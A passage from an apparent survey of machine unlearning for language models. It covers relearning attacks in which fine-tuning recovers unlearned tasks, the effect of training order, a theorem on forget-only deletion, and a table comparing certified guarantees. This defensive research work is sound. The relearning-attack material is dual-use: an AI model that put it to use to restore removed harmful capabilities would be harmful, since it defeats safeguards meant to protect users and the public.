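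They demonstrated the effect on BERT-Tiny, a very small language model, after unlearning a classification task. Recovering the task took 280 steps with the model in its original form and 25 after the model was rewritten in an equivalent form, although the two versions gave identical outputs before the attack. This was a single pair of runs, but the difference is large.

The order of training can also change how quickly a model relearns without changing the information it retains. The proof uses a model with one weight, trained on one harmful example labeled +1 or −1 and many safe examples labeled 0. Each safe example after the harmful one moves the weight closer to zero. With a step size of 0.1 and 50 later safe examples, the weight ends near +0.0005 or −0.0005. The harmful example then barely affects the model's predictions, but the weight's sign still matches the example's label. Relearning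 takes longer when the harmful example came earlier, even though the weight contains the same information.

Rosati and colleagues say that filtering and unlearning may still slow attacks in practice. To prove that they do, a developer would need to limit how much progress an attacker can make throughout the attack. The lift budget is an attempt at this, but only for attackers who take short steps.

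### Deleting without the retained data

Some methods, such as plain gradient ascent, use only the trained model and the forget set. In *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026) prove that no such method can have a tight guarantee for every learning algorithm.

An algorithm might take labelled points on a line and return the leftmost positive one. Two datasets can share this point but differ in their second-leftmost positive point. Both produce the same model at first, but deleting the shared point and retraining gives a different model for each. A method given only the original model and the deleted point can't determine which is right.

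If N datasets look the same before deletion and require clearly different models afterwards, an accurate method must have

ε ≥ ln N + (α/(α − 1)) · ln(1 − u)

Here u is the small probability of producing a model far from the right one, and α > 1 is the order of the Rényi divergence, which replaces (ε, δ) as the measure of closeness. With 1,000 such datasets and u near zero, ε is at least about 6.9. For the hard-margin support vector machine, a standard linear classifier, no accurate method can guarantee a finite ε for all datasets and requests.

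A model can avoid the problem by storing more information about its training data. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 points, each at one of a million possible positions. The ordinary algorithm keeps about 10 bits about its data, but to support the deletion of up to 100 points, it would have to keep on the order of 1,000 bits. Anyone who obtained the original weights of a model built for this kind of deletion could therefore learn more about its training data.

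The theorem applies to guarantees that must hold for every dataset, so it doesn't prove gradient ascent fails on a particular dataset. A developer who has kept the retain set can avoid the difficulty altogether.

### How the guarantees compare

The last column of the table gives the largest model in the relevant experiments. The last three rows list limits on what anyone can prove.

| Result | What it limits | Against whom | Main assumptions | Model size |
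|---|---|---|---|---|
| (ε, δ) certificate | Any test result, relative to the reference model | Anyone who has only the released weights, even after fine-tuning | An honest developer and a secret random draw; p must be known | About 11 million weights for removal after training |
| Output control, Alkhatib and colleagues | The share of admissible answers | Users whose questions resemble the calibration set | An unchanged system and a suitable grade | Any |
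| Sampling bound, Scholten and colleagues | The chance that the next answer leaks | Users who send the tested prompt | Unchanged weights and sampling settings | Any |
| Lift budget, Yin and colleagues | The rise in the margin | Fine-tuning with short, limited steps | Known slope and smoothness limits | 1 billion for the measured budgets |
| Raised curvature, Rosati and colleagues | The speed of fine-tuning | People who don't undo the rewriting | A smooth loss | 20 billion |
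| Limit on information-based proofs, Rosati and colleagues | Any promise of slow relearning | Attackers who use gradient descent | The proof uses only information in the released model | 6.9 billion |
| Limit on forget-only deletion, Radić and colleagues | How closely deletion can match retraining | No attacker needed | The method sees only the model and the forget set | Theory for simple learners |
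| Limit from training order, Yu and colleagues | How closely deletion can match retraining | No attacker needed | The method uses only gradients from the forget set | 14 billion; the proof covers linear regression |

Output control is the most practical of these guarantees for a model that stays on a company's servers. The company can run the test today on a model of any size, repeat it when users find new kinds of prompt, and withdraw the model if the rate rises. For downloaded weights, only the certificate covers an attacker with unlimited fine-tuning, and the protection it gives depends on how quickly the reference model would learn the same material.
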